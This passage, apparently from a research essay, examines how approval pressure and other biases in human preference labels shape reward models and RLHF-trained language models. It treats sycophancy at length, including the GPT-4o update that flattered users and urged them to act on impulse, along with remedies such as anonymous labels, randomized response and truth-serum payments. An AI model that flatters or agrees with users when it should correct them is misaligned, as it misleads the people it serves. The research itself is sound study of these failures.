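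Online text may also overrepresent extreme opinions. Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel argued in 2024 that a small share of users writes most posts, and that these users are more extreme than the rest. Suppose ten of a forum's 100 members hold extreme opinions and write 20 comments each, while the other 90 write one each. A model trained on the forum's text would then get 69% of its comments from those ten members. This can happen without any social pressure. The Pew and Reddit surveys both fit part of the argument, since people with stronger opinions were more willing to express them.

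Zhao and colleagues give an example that either silence or unrepresentative posters could explain. When a racist photograph of Virginia's governor surfaced in 2019, social media users condemned him and leading politicians demanded that he resign. A poll found that most Virginians, and especially Black Virginians, were more in favour of him staying. Some of his defenders may have been afraid to post, but many of his critics online probably didn't live in Virginia.

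Social pressure distorts online text in different directions on different forums. When people post under their own names to colleagues and relatives, the text probably overstates whatever that audience approves of. Pseudonymous forums may contain opinions that people would never express at work, but still too little disagreement with the forum's own majority. Opposition to abortion, for instance, was a minority opinion on r/politics and a majority one on r/conservative. Combining text from the two forums might balance the two sides overall, but it would still leave out many conservatives who support abortion rights and liberals who oppose them, making the writers look more polarised than they are.

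### Comparing posts with private answers

Researchers could measure the distortion by asking a random sample of a forum's members for their opinions in an anonymous survey, then comparing the answers with the forum's text. They would need permission to link each member's answers to their comments without revealing the member's name, and copies of comments saved before moderators could remove them. Zhao and colleagues recommend linking surveys to past comments and votes, but the service they used to recruit participants limited their collection of data such as usernames.

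The table shows how the results might look for support for assisted dying on a hypothetical forum.

| What the researchers count | Support (%) | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Private opinions of all members | 60 | |
| The same opinions, weighted by how much each member posts on any subject | 52 | Who posts |
| Private opinions behind the comments on assisted dying | 42 | What people hold back |
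| Opinions those comments express | 36 | What people misstate |
| Opinions in the comments that remain after moderation | 30 | What moderators remove |

The text understates support by 30 points, but falsification accounts for only 6 of them. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows might attribute the whole gap to lying. The 10 points attributed to holding back could partly reflect a lack of interest, so the survey would also have to ask members whether they thought the forum agreed with them. Members who agree to link their accounts may also have less to hide than those who refuse.

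In a simpler experiment to test the votes, researchers could show members pairs of comments from SHP with the scores and usernames hidden, and ask them privately which is better. Some choices would differ from the labels just because tastes vary. But if members disagreed with the labels much more often on politics than on cooking, even for pairs with similar score gaps, herding or pressure would be a likely reason.

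## What reward models learn from labels shaped by approval

A misreported preference affects an AI system only if its effect persists through training. A small addition to the Bradley-Terry formula makes it possible to work out how approval pressure changes a reward model's scores and, in turn, the responses of a language model trained on those scores.

### Adding approval to the formula

Take again the user who wants comments on his short story, where response A is encouraging and response B is blunt. Let u be the value a rater privately places on a response, and d the approval she expects for choosing it. The number λ measures how strongly approval influences her, and it is zero if she thinks nobody can trace her choice. The simplest model adds the two influences:

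P(A over B) = σ(Δu + λΔd)

Here Δu is A's private value minus B's, and Δd is the difference in expected approval.

Suppose raters privately find B a little better, so that Δu = −0.5. Without pressure, about 38% of them choose A, since σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38. Now suppose that choosing A looks kinder, which adds λΔd = 1.5 and brings the total to 1. About 73% then choose A, so most labels favour A even though the raters still privately prefer B.

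A developer who fits scores to these labels gets a gap of 1.0, which is Δu + λΔd. Each response's fitted score therefore tends towards u + λd, plus a constant that is the same for every response. More labels reduce the standard error of A's share, from about 4.4 percentage points with 100 labels to about 0.4 with 10,000, but the share still settles on 73% rather than 38%.

The pressure term is zero when neither response is safer, and it has less effect when raters strongly prefer one response. If Δu were −3, the same pressure would raise A's share only from 5% to 18%. But a reward model scores responses by their features rather than learning each pair separately, so if raters reward an encouraging tone under pressure, the model may also reward that tone in conversations where raters felt no pressure.

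### Random mistakes and shared pressure

Random errors do much less damage. Suppose there is no pressure, but careless clicking reverses 20% of the labels. A then gets 0.8 × 38% + 0.2 × 62%, or about 43%. B still wins, and the gap between their rewards shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3. Random reversals do not change which response comes out ahead unless they affect at least half of the labels.

The result is different if some raters always choose A and the rest choose as they would in private. If c is the share who always choose A, the majority flips when

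c + (1 − c) × 0.38 = 0.5

which gives a c of about 0.2. So one conforming rater in five is enough to turn a 62% majority for B into a tie, and a few more will reverse it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who use similar algebra for raters under strain, add that raters who share working conditions provide less information than the same number of independent raters. In their example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Their labels contain about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the result less precise but doesn't change the average shift. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate AI responses, so the figure of 48 is only illustrative.

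### How training enlarges the gap

Developers usually train a language model to earn high scores without moving too far from the model they started with. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. KL-regularized training tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL divergence

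where β is the price of moving away from the starting model. A small β lets the model chase high scores more aggressively.

The optimal solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its score, then rescales the results to sum to one. This multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). With β = 0.5, the private gap of −0.5 multiplies A's odds by e^(−1), or about 0.37, and the pressure term multiplies them by e^(1.5/0.5) = e³, or about 20.

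The last column of the table assumes a starting model that writes A and B equally often and nothing else.

| How raters choose | Labels for A | Fitted gap | A's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privately | 38% | −0.5 | 27% |
| Privately, with 20% of labels reversed at random | 43% | −0.3 | 36% |
| 30% always choose A, the rest choose privately | 56% | +0.3 | 63% |
| All feel pressure worth 1.5 | 73% | +1.0 | 88% |

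Training exaggerates sincere preferences too, increasing B's private majority from 62% to 73%. Approval pressure is a problem because it can put the wrong response ahead before training exaggerates the lead.

Even slight pressure can matter if β is small. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that moving raters from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the gap. That multiplies the odds by about 1.3 when β is 0.5, but by about 3.3 when β is 0.1.

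These figures describe a perfectly trained model, which real training only approximates. They also depend on the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that the change in a behaviour depends partly on how much the starting model's responses vary. If the starting model flatters a user once in 10,000 responses, multiplying the odds by 20 raises the rate to only 0.2%. The effect is greatest when the starting model has a substantial chance both of flattering the user and of not doing so.

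### Why choices alone cannot reveal the pressure

The labels on the short story give a gap of 1.0. A private preference of −0.5 plus pressure of 1.5 would produce that gap, and so would a sincere preference of 1.0 for encouragement with no pressure. Both explanations predict the same share of labels for A in any sample the developer collects under the same conditions.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general version of this. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the actions. Any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. So even someone who could predict everything a rater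 does could not rule out any account of her preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the simplest accounts of a rater's choices are absurd, so choosing the simplest one would not help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could express an account. For instance, the rater might want exactly what she chooses and be perfectly rational, or want the opposite of everything she chooses and be perfectly irrational. Either account needs little more than a description of her behaviour, whereas a realistic one must also describe her biases. Any realistic account also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which both her wants and her way of pursuing them are reversed. The argument depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language, which they acknowledge is an unsolved problem.

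They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which cannot come from the behaviour itself. Observers may still be able to find reasonable ones, because people constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree. For raters, one plausible assumption is that privacy reduces λ and leaves u unchanged. A developer who accepts this can learn something by comparing labels given in private with labels given under observation, but she cannot determine whether to accept it from ordinary labels, however many she collects.

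Measuring d directly would not solve the problem either. If outsiders score how safe each response looks and those scores predict what raters choose, the raters may have been protecting themselves, or they may sincerely like careful answers.

### Corrupting labels on purpose

To find out how reward models respond to bad labels, Wu trained them on Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 0% to 50% of the pairs. He used two language models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 pairs whose labels he had not changed.

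DeBERTa's reward margin, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses, halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, and Gemma's halved at about 33%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scored higher, hardly changed. It fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, and DeBERTa's was still above 61% with 30% swapped.

The formula predicts roughly this result, because random reversals shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order, and accuracy depends only on the order. But with 10% of labels swapped, the model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Most of those changes must have cancelled out in the accuracy figure, with some pairs becoming right and others wrong.

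Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, choosing pairs by their margin. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, while swapping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Swapping the closest pairs changed 40% of DeBERTa's rankings on the test set, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random.

This is worrying because approval is most likely to decide a label when a rater has only a slight preference. But two responses with similar reward model scores may not seem close to a person, who might have a firm opinion about a subject the model scores inaccurately.

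Wu also generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best from samples of different sizes, a method called best-of-N. He judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. Picking with a model trained on 50% swapped labels was no better than picking at random, but that model's own scores kept rising as the samples grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the failure.

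Wu's swaps did not favour any kind of response, so they are evidence about noise and fragile pairs, not about social pressure. Accuracy would probably be an even less reliable sign of pressure, because a company normally tests a reward model on labels from the same raters who supplied the training data, whereas Wu kept his test labels clean. In the short-story example, the best possible guess about a rater's choice is right 62% of the time when she chooses privately and 73% of the time under pressure. Pressure makes the raters more predictable, so it would make the reward model look more accurate.

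### Where reward models depart from people's choices

The derivation assumes that a reward model faithfully reproduces the pattern in its labels. Real reward models also learn crude cues that predict which response people will choose, and may rely on those cues more than people do.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, they used 100 queries and took the majority view of three people. Four reward models disagreed with that majority in about 39% of cases on average. The features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so the model tended to favour what people slightly disliked.

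The training data may explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, people chose the response with jargon 54% of the time and the response with a list 66% of the time, when only one of the two had that feature. The model apparently turned a mild preference in the labels into a strong one. If approval pressure produces a similarly mild preference for cautious phrasing, for example, a reward model might exaggerate that too.

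Flattery was an exception, because the reward models chose flattering responses about as often as people did, or somewhat less. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose them 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, so replacing human raters with AI judges could increase flattery. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues still found problems with flattery, length and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models.

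The human answers in this study are an imperfect standard because approval pressure may have affected them too. The paid workers who gave them had to justify their choices in writing and were warned that careless submissions could be rejected. The comparison would not reveal any effect of this pressure.

Social stereotypes are a more direct test of whether reward models favour what people can say in public. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (first titled *Misaligned by Reward*), Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models and examined five closely. One of their tests gives the start of a short passage and two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Leading reward models scored the contradicting continuation higher for race and religion, but the stereotypical one higher for gender and occupation. These results averaged close to zero, which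 made the models look neutral.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that models with better scores on a standard benchmark tended to be better at avoiding racial stereotypes (a correlation of 0.56 across 24 models) but worse at avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37). Approval pressure could explain this pattern if raters expected more trouble for endorsing a racial stereotype than one about nurses or engineers. But raters may sincerely have found the racial stereotypes more offensive, and the researchers did not study raters.

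Their work on ethics shows how much such measurements can depend on the prompt. One model put the more pleasant of two situations first only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers changed the prompt to ask for a pleasant situation, the figure rose to 69%.

A reward model's leanings may come from the language model it was built from rather than from labels. Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models built from different language models had different values even when the preference data and training process were identical. The paper traced these differences to the original language models and found that they persisted when the source and amount of preference data changed. A reward model that favours respectable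 answers may therefore have learned this preference from online text before it was trained on any labels. Some of that text was written for an audience, so social pressure could still be the ultimate cause, but changing how raters work would not remove the preference.

### Agreement with the user

Researchers have measured the preference for responses that agree with the user more thoroughly than any other bias in preference data. It is a useful test case because they can often check whether the user was right. An AI system is sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters its user when it should correct them.

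A rater who marks the agreeable response as better because she enjoys being agreed with is reporting her real preference, and her enjoyment is part of u in the formula. A rater who thinks the short story is bad but picks the response praising it to avoid looking unkind is responding to λd. Shapira and colleagues also mention that a rater may share the user's mistaken belief and therefore think the agreeable response is correct.

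The best-known early evidence is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views, with truthfulness and other qualities held constant. Many researchers concluded that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

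A study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), complicates this conclusion. The researchers took 41,783 exchanges in which the user had made a claim, drawn from three datasets, and had an AI grader judge whether the claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

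The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable response and how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap is the difference between these two rates, in percentage points.

| | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
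| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On average, people preferred responses that agreed with the user, but often the user was right, and in those cases the preference is not a fault in the data. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured responses that agreed with them, but the annotators of Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values in five countries, did not. Some of these categories may be small. With just over 100 comparisons, half of them ties, the standard error would be about 7 points, so the true value behind the −2.3 could easily be zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple account in which raters generally like flattery and pass that preference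 on to models.

Approval pressure also makes it hard to explain the differences between the datasets. Chatbot Arena's voters have almost no audience, yet they had the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. The more likely explanation is that they liked being told they were right. Paid annotators have more reason to worry about how a choice looks, and endorsing a bad moral argument looks worse than correcting it, so approval pressure may even have reduced sycophancy in Community Alignment. The datasets also differ in their users, instructions and the models that wrote the responses, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of approval pressure.

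### Small preferences and large effects

A small gap in the data can have a large effect on the trained model. Excluding ties, the people who labeled Anthropic's data preferred the more agreeable response in 59% of comparisons. If the responses differed only in agreement, the more agreeable one's fitted score would be about 0.35 higher. Training would then multiply its odds by about 2 if β were 0.5, and by about 35 if β were 0.1. The calculation is crude, because responses that agree with the user differ from others in many ways, but it shows why the averages in Meta's data are less reassuring than they look.

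Counting wins can also overstate the reward for agreement. Shapira and colleagues proved that, under the Bradley-Terry model, whether agreement earns more reward on average depends on how decisively responses win as well as how often, so a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. If an agreeable response beats a correction by 60% to 40% in nine comparisons out of ten and loses by 99% to 1% in the tenth, each win adds about 0.41 to agreement's total reward advantage and the loss subtracts about 4.6. The average reward then slightly favours correction.

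To test whether real reward models favor agreement or correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The responses that agreed with the mistake had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest.

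They then used best-of-N to select responses. Picking from larger samples produced more sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less on the others. This is good evidence that a bias in the reward changes behaviour in the expected direction. It doesn't show what caused the bias, since the reward models may have failed to detect some of the mistakes.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest comparing raters who judge answers to their own prompts with raters who judge answers to other people's. They expect more sycophancy when raters judge answers to their own prompts, because people who wrote a mistake into a prompt probably believe it, but they did not test this. The comparison would help separate the effect of shared mistakes from that of politeness, although people may also enjoy agreement more when it is directed at them.

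Sycophancy can arise without any human rater, so a company whose assistant flatters people could be wrong to blame its raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge reward agreement. They wrote grading rules that emphasised each value and others that suppressed it, and trained a small model with each kind. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the rules emphasised the values than when they suppressed them. In a separate test of 14 finished models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

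### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs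 data from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company had no test specifically for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It finished the rollout on a Friday, decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

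Users in this episode had no reviewer to please, so their ratings probably recorded what they sincerely liked at that moment, which makes it a poor example of preference falsification. If asked, the same users might have said that an assistant should not encourage an angry person to act rashly. If so, the rollback supports learning from people's considered standards more than learning from what they enjoy in private.

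OpenAI did not explain what its primary signal was based on. If the signal drew on paid raters who judged responses against guidelines, then their more public judgments had restrained a tendency that private reactions encouraged. Ratings may not have been the only source of excessive support. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had designed ChatGPT's default personality to be supportive and that such qualities can have unintended side effects.

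### The links that researchers have tested

The effect of a shared lean in raters' labels on a model's behaviour, whatever the cause of the lean, is much better established than the effect of social pressure on the labels. If raters share a lean, the Bradley-Terry formula guarantees that an ideal reward model will learn it, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' results suggest that real ones can exaggerate it. Shapira and colleagues showed that a reward model's lean towards agreement then changes which responses it selects.

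The claim that approval pressure biases raters' choices at all is still an inference from other kinds of experiments with students, survey respondents and online workers. The size of λΔd is therefore unknown, and the 1.5 in the short-story example is only an illustration. The direction of λΔd is also uncertain, since a rater worried about approval might choose the response that praises a bad story but the one that corrects a bad moral argument.

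Nobody appears to have compared labels that raters gave privately with labels that could be traced back to them, or the language models trained on each. Until someone does, a sycophantic or evasive assistant is weak evidence that its raters hid their real preferences, because their sincere tastes, the original language model or the company's instructions could also have caused this behavior.

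## Whether the bias can be detected and corrected

Developers cannot tell from ordinary preference labels whether a rater was sincere, so to find out they have to change how they collect the labels. They could hide who gave each label, add random noise to it, pay raters for honesty, or stop asking people altogether. These methods address different causes of misreporting, and not all of them reduce the pressure to give answers that others approve of.

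### Comparing anonymous and traceable labels

The most direct test randomly assigns raters to two groups that see the same comparisons, with the same guidelines and pay. Raters in the traceable group know a reviewer can connect each label to their account. For the anonymous group, the software stores labels without account numbers, and the company pays for the batch as a whole.

Suppose both groups compare the encouraging response to the short story (A) with the blunt one (B). In the traceable group 73% choose A, and in the anonymous group 45% do. The developer converts each share to log-odds, ln(share choosing A / share choosing B), which gives the gap between the two fitted scores. Splitting each gap into private preference (Δu) and approval pressure (λΔd) gives

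traceable: Δu + λ₁Δd = 1.0

anonymous: Δu + λ₂Δd = −0.2

difference: (λ₁ − λ₂)Δd = 1.2

The private preference cancels out, so 1.2 is the pressure that traceability adds. The developer could subtract this amount from scores fitted to a much larger set of traceable labels, provided those labels concern the same kind of question.

The experiment recovers the private preference only if anonymous raters feel no pressure. The same labels fit two cases equally well. If λ₂ is zero, 45% of raters privately prefer A. If anonymous raters still feel pressure of 0.3, the private gap is −0.5 and only 38% do.

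Anonymity probably would not remove all the pressure. Raters may doubt the promise, or keep to habits they learned on projects where somebody checked their labels. The developer could test for this by adding a third group with stronger protection, such as having a university hold the labels. If the third group chose A less often than the anonymous group, the ordinary promise had not removed all the pressure. If the two groups chose alike, there might be no pressure left, or raters might distrust both promises equally. A rater who picks A because she likes to think of herself as kind would pick it in any group.

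Pooling the labels can also hide much of the effect. Suppose half of the raters strongly prefer A (a private gap of 3 in log-odds) and half strongly prefer B (a gap of −3). Pressure of 1.5 toward A raises A's share from 95% to 99% in the first half and from 5% to 18% in the second. The overall share rises from 50% to about 59%, which converts to an estimated pressure of 0.35 instead of 1.5. To avoid this, the developer needs many labels from each rater and a model that lets preferences vary by rater.

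To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as small as 50% to 52%, the developer would need about 9,800 independent labels in each group, and more if the same people supply many of them.

Besides comparisons with a correct answer, Eckman and colleagues suggest checks from survey practice that would show whether anonymous raters were taking less care. These include recording how long people spend on each screen and inserting items with instructions to choose a particular option. If anonymous raters took as long and passed as many checks as identified raters, carelessness would be an unlikely reason for a difference in their choices.

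Researchers have already tried the parts of this design separately. Braghieri ran an experiment on students with an audience, and Kern and colleagues ran one on different versions of a labeling task.

### Adding noise to each label

Randomized response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects people even when someone can read their individual answers. A rater chooses A or B, and a chance device records her real choice with probability q and the opposite otherwise. If a share p of raters choose A, the share of labels that say A is

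observed = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the estimate:

p = (observed − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

If q = 0.75 and 45% of the labels are A, then p = (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 40%. The developer learns the overall share of raters who prefer A without knowing what any one rater chose.

This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the standard error, which makes the sampling variance about four times as large. With 1,000 labels, the standard error rises from about 1.5 percentage points to about 3.1.

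The protection is also only partial. In this example, two-thirds of the raters whose label says A actually chose A, so a reviewer who sees that label still learns something. Choosing A raises the chance of a recorded A from 25% to 75%, instead of from 0% to 100%. If the reviewer takes labels at face value, this halves the effect of a rater's choice on her reputation. In the short-story example, pressure worth 1.5 would fall to 0.75, and 56% of raters would choose A. That is closer to the private 38% than the traceable 73% was, but most raters would still choose the wrong response. Setting q to 0.55 would lower the figure to 41%, but would multiply the variance by about 100.

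Randomized response has one good result with people, since it was among the most accurate methods in the Mississippi referendum study.

### Training a reward model on noisy labels

In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) worked out how to fit a reward model to labels randomized in this way. They wanted to protect raters from an attacker who might expose their choices, and they did not discuss social pressure.

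The number ε measures privacy protection, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The rater's real choice can change the probability of any recorded label by a factor of at most e^ε. If the real choice is recorded with probability q = 0.75 and flipped otherwise, that factor is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

The obvious way to fit the scores is to write down the probability of each noisy label and maximize it. Chowdhury and colleagues could guarantee good results from this method only when the noise was fairly weak, so they designed a loss function that corrects for the random flips at any level of privacy. Their bound on the error is larger than the bound without privacy by a factor of

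(e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1)

which is 2 when ε is ln 3, matching the doubled standard error in the survey estimate. They also proved that no other method with the same protection could do much better in general. Their proofs assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of known features, and their simulations used 1,000 to 10,000 artificial comparisons, so they show that the statistics work but not how people would behave.

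*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) uses a loss that in effect applies Warner's correction to every label. With q = 0.75, a recorded A counts as 1.5 votes for A and a recorded B as −0.5. If 45 of 100 labels are A, the total for A is 67.5 − 27.5 = 40, the same estimate as before. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies the same kind of noise to KL-regularized training, both on a fixed dataset and with labels that arrive during training.

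Whether noise relieves approval pressure depends heavily on when it is added. Chowdhury and colleagues also analysed a "central" version, in which the company sees the true labels and adds noise only when it fits the model. This version loses much less accuracy, but a reviewer inside the company can still read what each rater chose. The same problem affects the version of randomized response in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026), which randomizes a group's combined answer after collecting the individual ones. Both methods could hide raters' answers from outsiders without making raters feel freer to answer honestly.

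*SquareχPO* (2025) distinguishes labels corrupted before randomization from those corrupted afterwards, a distinction that also applies to nervous raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, but one rater in ten always wants to be recorded as choosing B. If the software randomizes the labels, these raters click B first and the corrected estimate is 54%. If raters toss their own coins, they can ignore the result and write B. Then 49.5% of labels say A, and the corrected estimate is 49%. The formula treats the extra B labels as expected random noise, so it magnifies the effect of dishonesty after the coin toss. Letting the software randomize avoids this, but raters then have to trust that it deletes their original choice.

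In paid rating work, one person may label hundreds of items, which weakens the protection that randomized response gives them. A rater who always chooses the frank answer in 20 similar comparisons would have about 15 frank labels on record, while one who never does would have about 5, so a reviewer could easily tell them apart. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) shows that randomized response is nearly optimal for protecting single labels but becomes very inaccurate when it has to protect all of a rater's labels and each rater submits many. Spreading contested comparisons over many people would help.

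If the guidelines require a particular label, a rater who follows them will choose it however well the software protects her.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

A company can use pay to encourage honesty, though a bonus for agreeing with other raters does the reverse when a rater thinks she is in the minority. In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which pays people for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Each person gives her own answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. Her answer then earns

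score = ln(actual share giving that answer / average prediction of that share)

where the average is a geometric mean. She also earns more the closer her prediction is to the actual shares, so she has no reason to misstate it.

Raters can therefore lose money by giving the majority answer. If 55% of raters choose the encouraging response to the short story but everyone predicted that 70% would, that answer scores ln(0.55/0.70), or −0.24, while the blunt response scores ln(0.45/0.30), or +0.41.

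Raters score better by answering honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose raters know that either 70% or 30% of them prefer the blunt response, and consider the two cases equally likely. A rater who prefers the blunt response thinks there is a 70% chance that most others do too, and predicts that 58% will choose it. A rater who prefers the encouraging response predicts that 42% will choose the blunt one. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are as follows.

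| Share who prefer the blunt response | Score for choosing blunt | Score for choosing encouraging |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.28 | −0.43 |
| 30% | −0.43 | +0.28 |

The rater who prefers the blunt response gives the top row a 70% chance. She expects to earn about 0.07 by choosing the blunt response and to lose about 0.22 by choosing the encouraging one, so she expects to do about 0.29 better by answering honestly.

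The argument requires a large group of people who start from the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, though the company doesn't have to know those beliefs. People must also want to maximize their scores, and those with different opinions must make different predictions. Most importantly, the other raters must be honest. If nearly all of them hide a preference for the blunt response, so that 10% choose it when the group predicted 15%, the few who admit to it score −0.41. Pluralistic ignorance would help if people answered truthfully, because a view that everyone underestimates is by definition more common than predicted, but it gives nobody a reason to be honest while the others hide their preference.

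The Bayesian truth serum also leaves the rater's label visible, so the payment for honesty has to outweigh the cost of disapproval. At 10 cents a point, the honest answer's advantage of 0.29 points is worth about 3 cents. A rater who expects an unpopular choice to cost her 10 cents in future work would still hide her opinion. The company would have to pay about 35 cents a point for her to gain by reporting it.

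*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports experiments in which people said whether they recognized brand names and scientific terms, a third of which did not exist. The scoring heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize the invented ones, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. Claiming to know an invented term is a reasonable stand-in for trying to look good, but the researchers could check those answers, which nobody can do for a preference. MIT's *bayesian truth serum* page lists artistic judgments, which are closer to rating work, among the projects that apply the method.

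Some AI researchers apply the Bayesian truth serum to models instead of raters. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) had a language model answer the same true-or-false question many times and predict the distribution of its answers, then used the serum's score as the training reward. Under pressure from a user, the original model changed its answer 23% of the time and the trained model 4%. Accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, and the training used no human labels.

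The serum's guarantee of honesty probably doesn't explain this. Mytsyk and colleagues found that a related scheme that asks for no predictions also worked, while two other schemes that make honesty an equilibrium did not. They conjecture that the successful schemes worked because they give an extra reward for rarer answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) similarly scores a model's answer by how much it helps an AI judge predict other models' answers. These methods may make a model less sycophantic, but they don't show what raters privately preferred.

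### Raters who want to steer the model

People can also misreport their preferences to influence what the model learns. A rater who wants blunter assistants might exaggerate her dislike of warmth, even if no one can see her labels. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) looked for training methods under which such a rater wouldn't benefit from exaggerating.

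An example adapted from theirs shows the problem. One rater values only frankness and the other only warmth. Response A has half a unit of each, while response B has three-quarters of a unit of frankness and no warmth. If both raters are honest, A has a total benefit of 1 and B has 0.75, so the system learns to give A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes frankness, A's apparent total falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75, and the system learns to give B. She gains a quarter of a unit and the other rater loses half a unit.

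Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that one strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. A method that never rewards lying would prevent this, but with k raters its worst-case total benefit is at most 1/k of the best possible, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater's preferences or choose between two fixed options.

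Their compromise is to estimate each rater's values separately, take the median for each feature, and choose the model that does best under the most pessimistic plausible medians. Exaggeration has little effect on a median. If five raters value warmth at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the last one claims 50, the median is still 3. Under extra assumptions, including that a model can vary each feature independently, the most a rater can gain by lying halves when she supplies four times as many labels. However, the method needs many labels from each rater. It guarantees a limit on its losses, but part of that limit grows with the number of raters. If the number of raters doubles, each must supply four times as many labels to keep that part from rising.

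Taking the median rating would do little about approval pressure. A rater who fears a reviewer's disapproval benefits from giving the label the reviewer wants, so she would still have a reason to misreport even if her label had no influence on the model. Pressure that affects all raters also shifts the median. If all five raters overstate the value of warmth by 1.5 points to look kind, the median rises from 3 to 4.5.

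### AI judges under pressure

Developers can avoid a rater's fear of losing work by having a language model compare the responses instead. Besides his experiment on people, Wu tested fifteen models from eight providers as judges on 200 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data.

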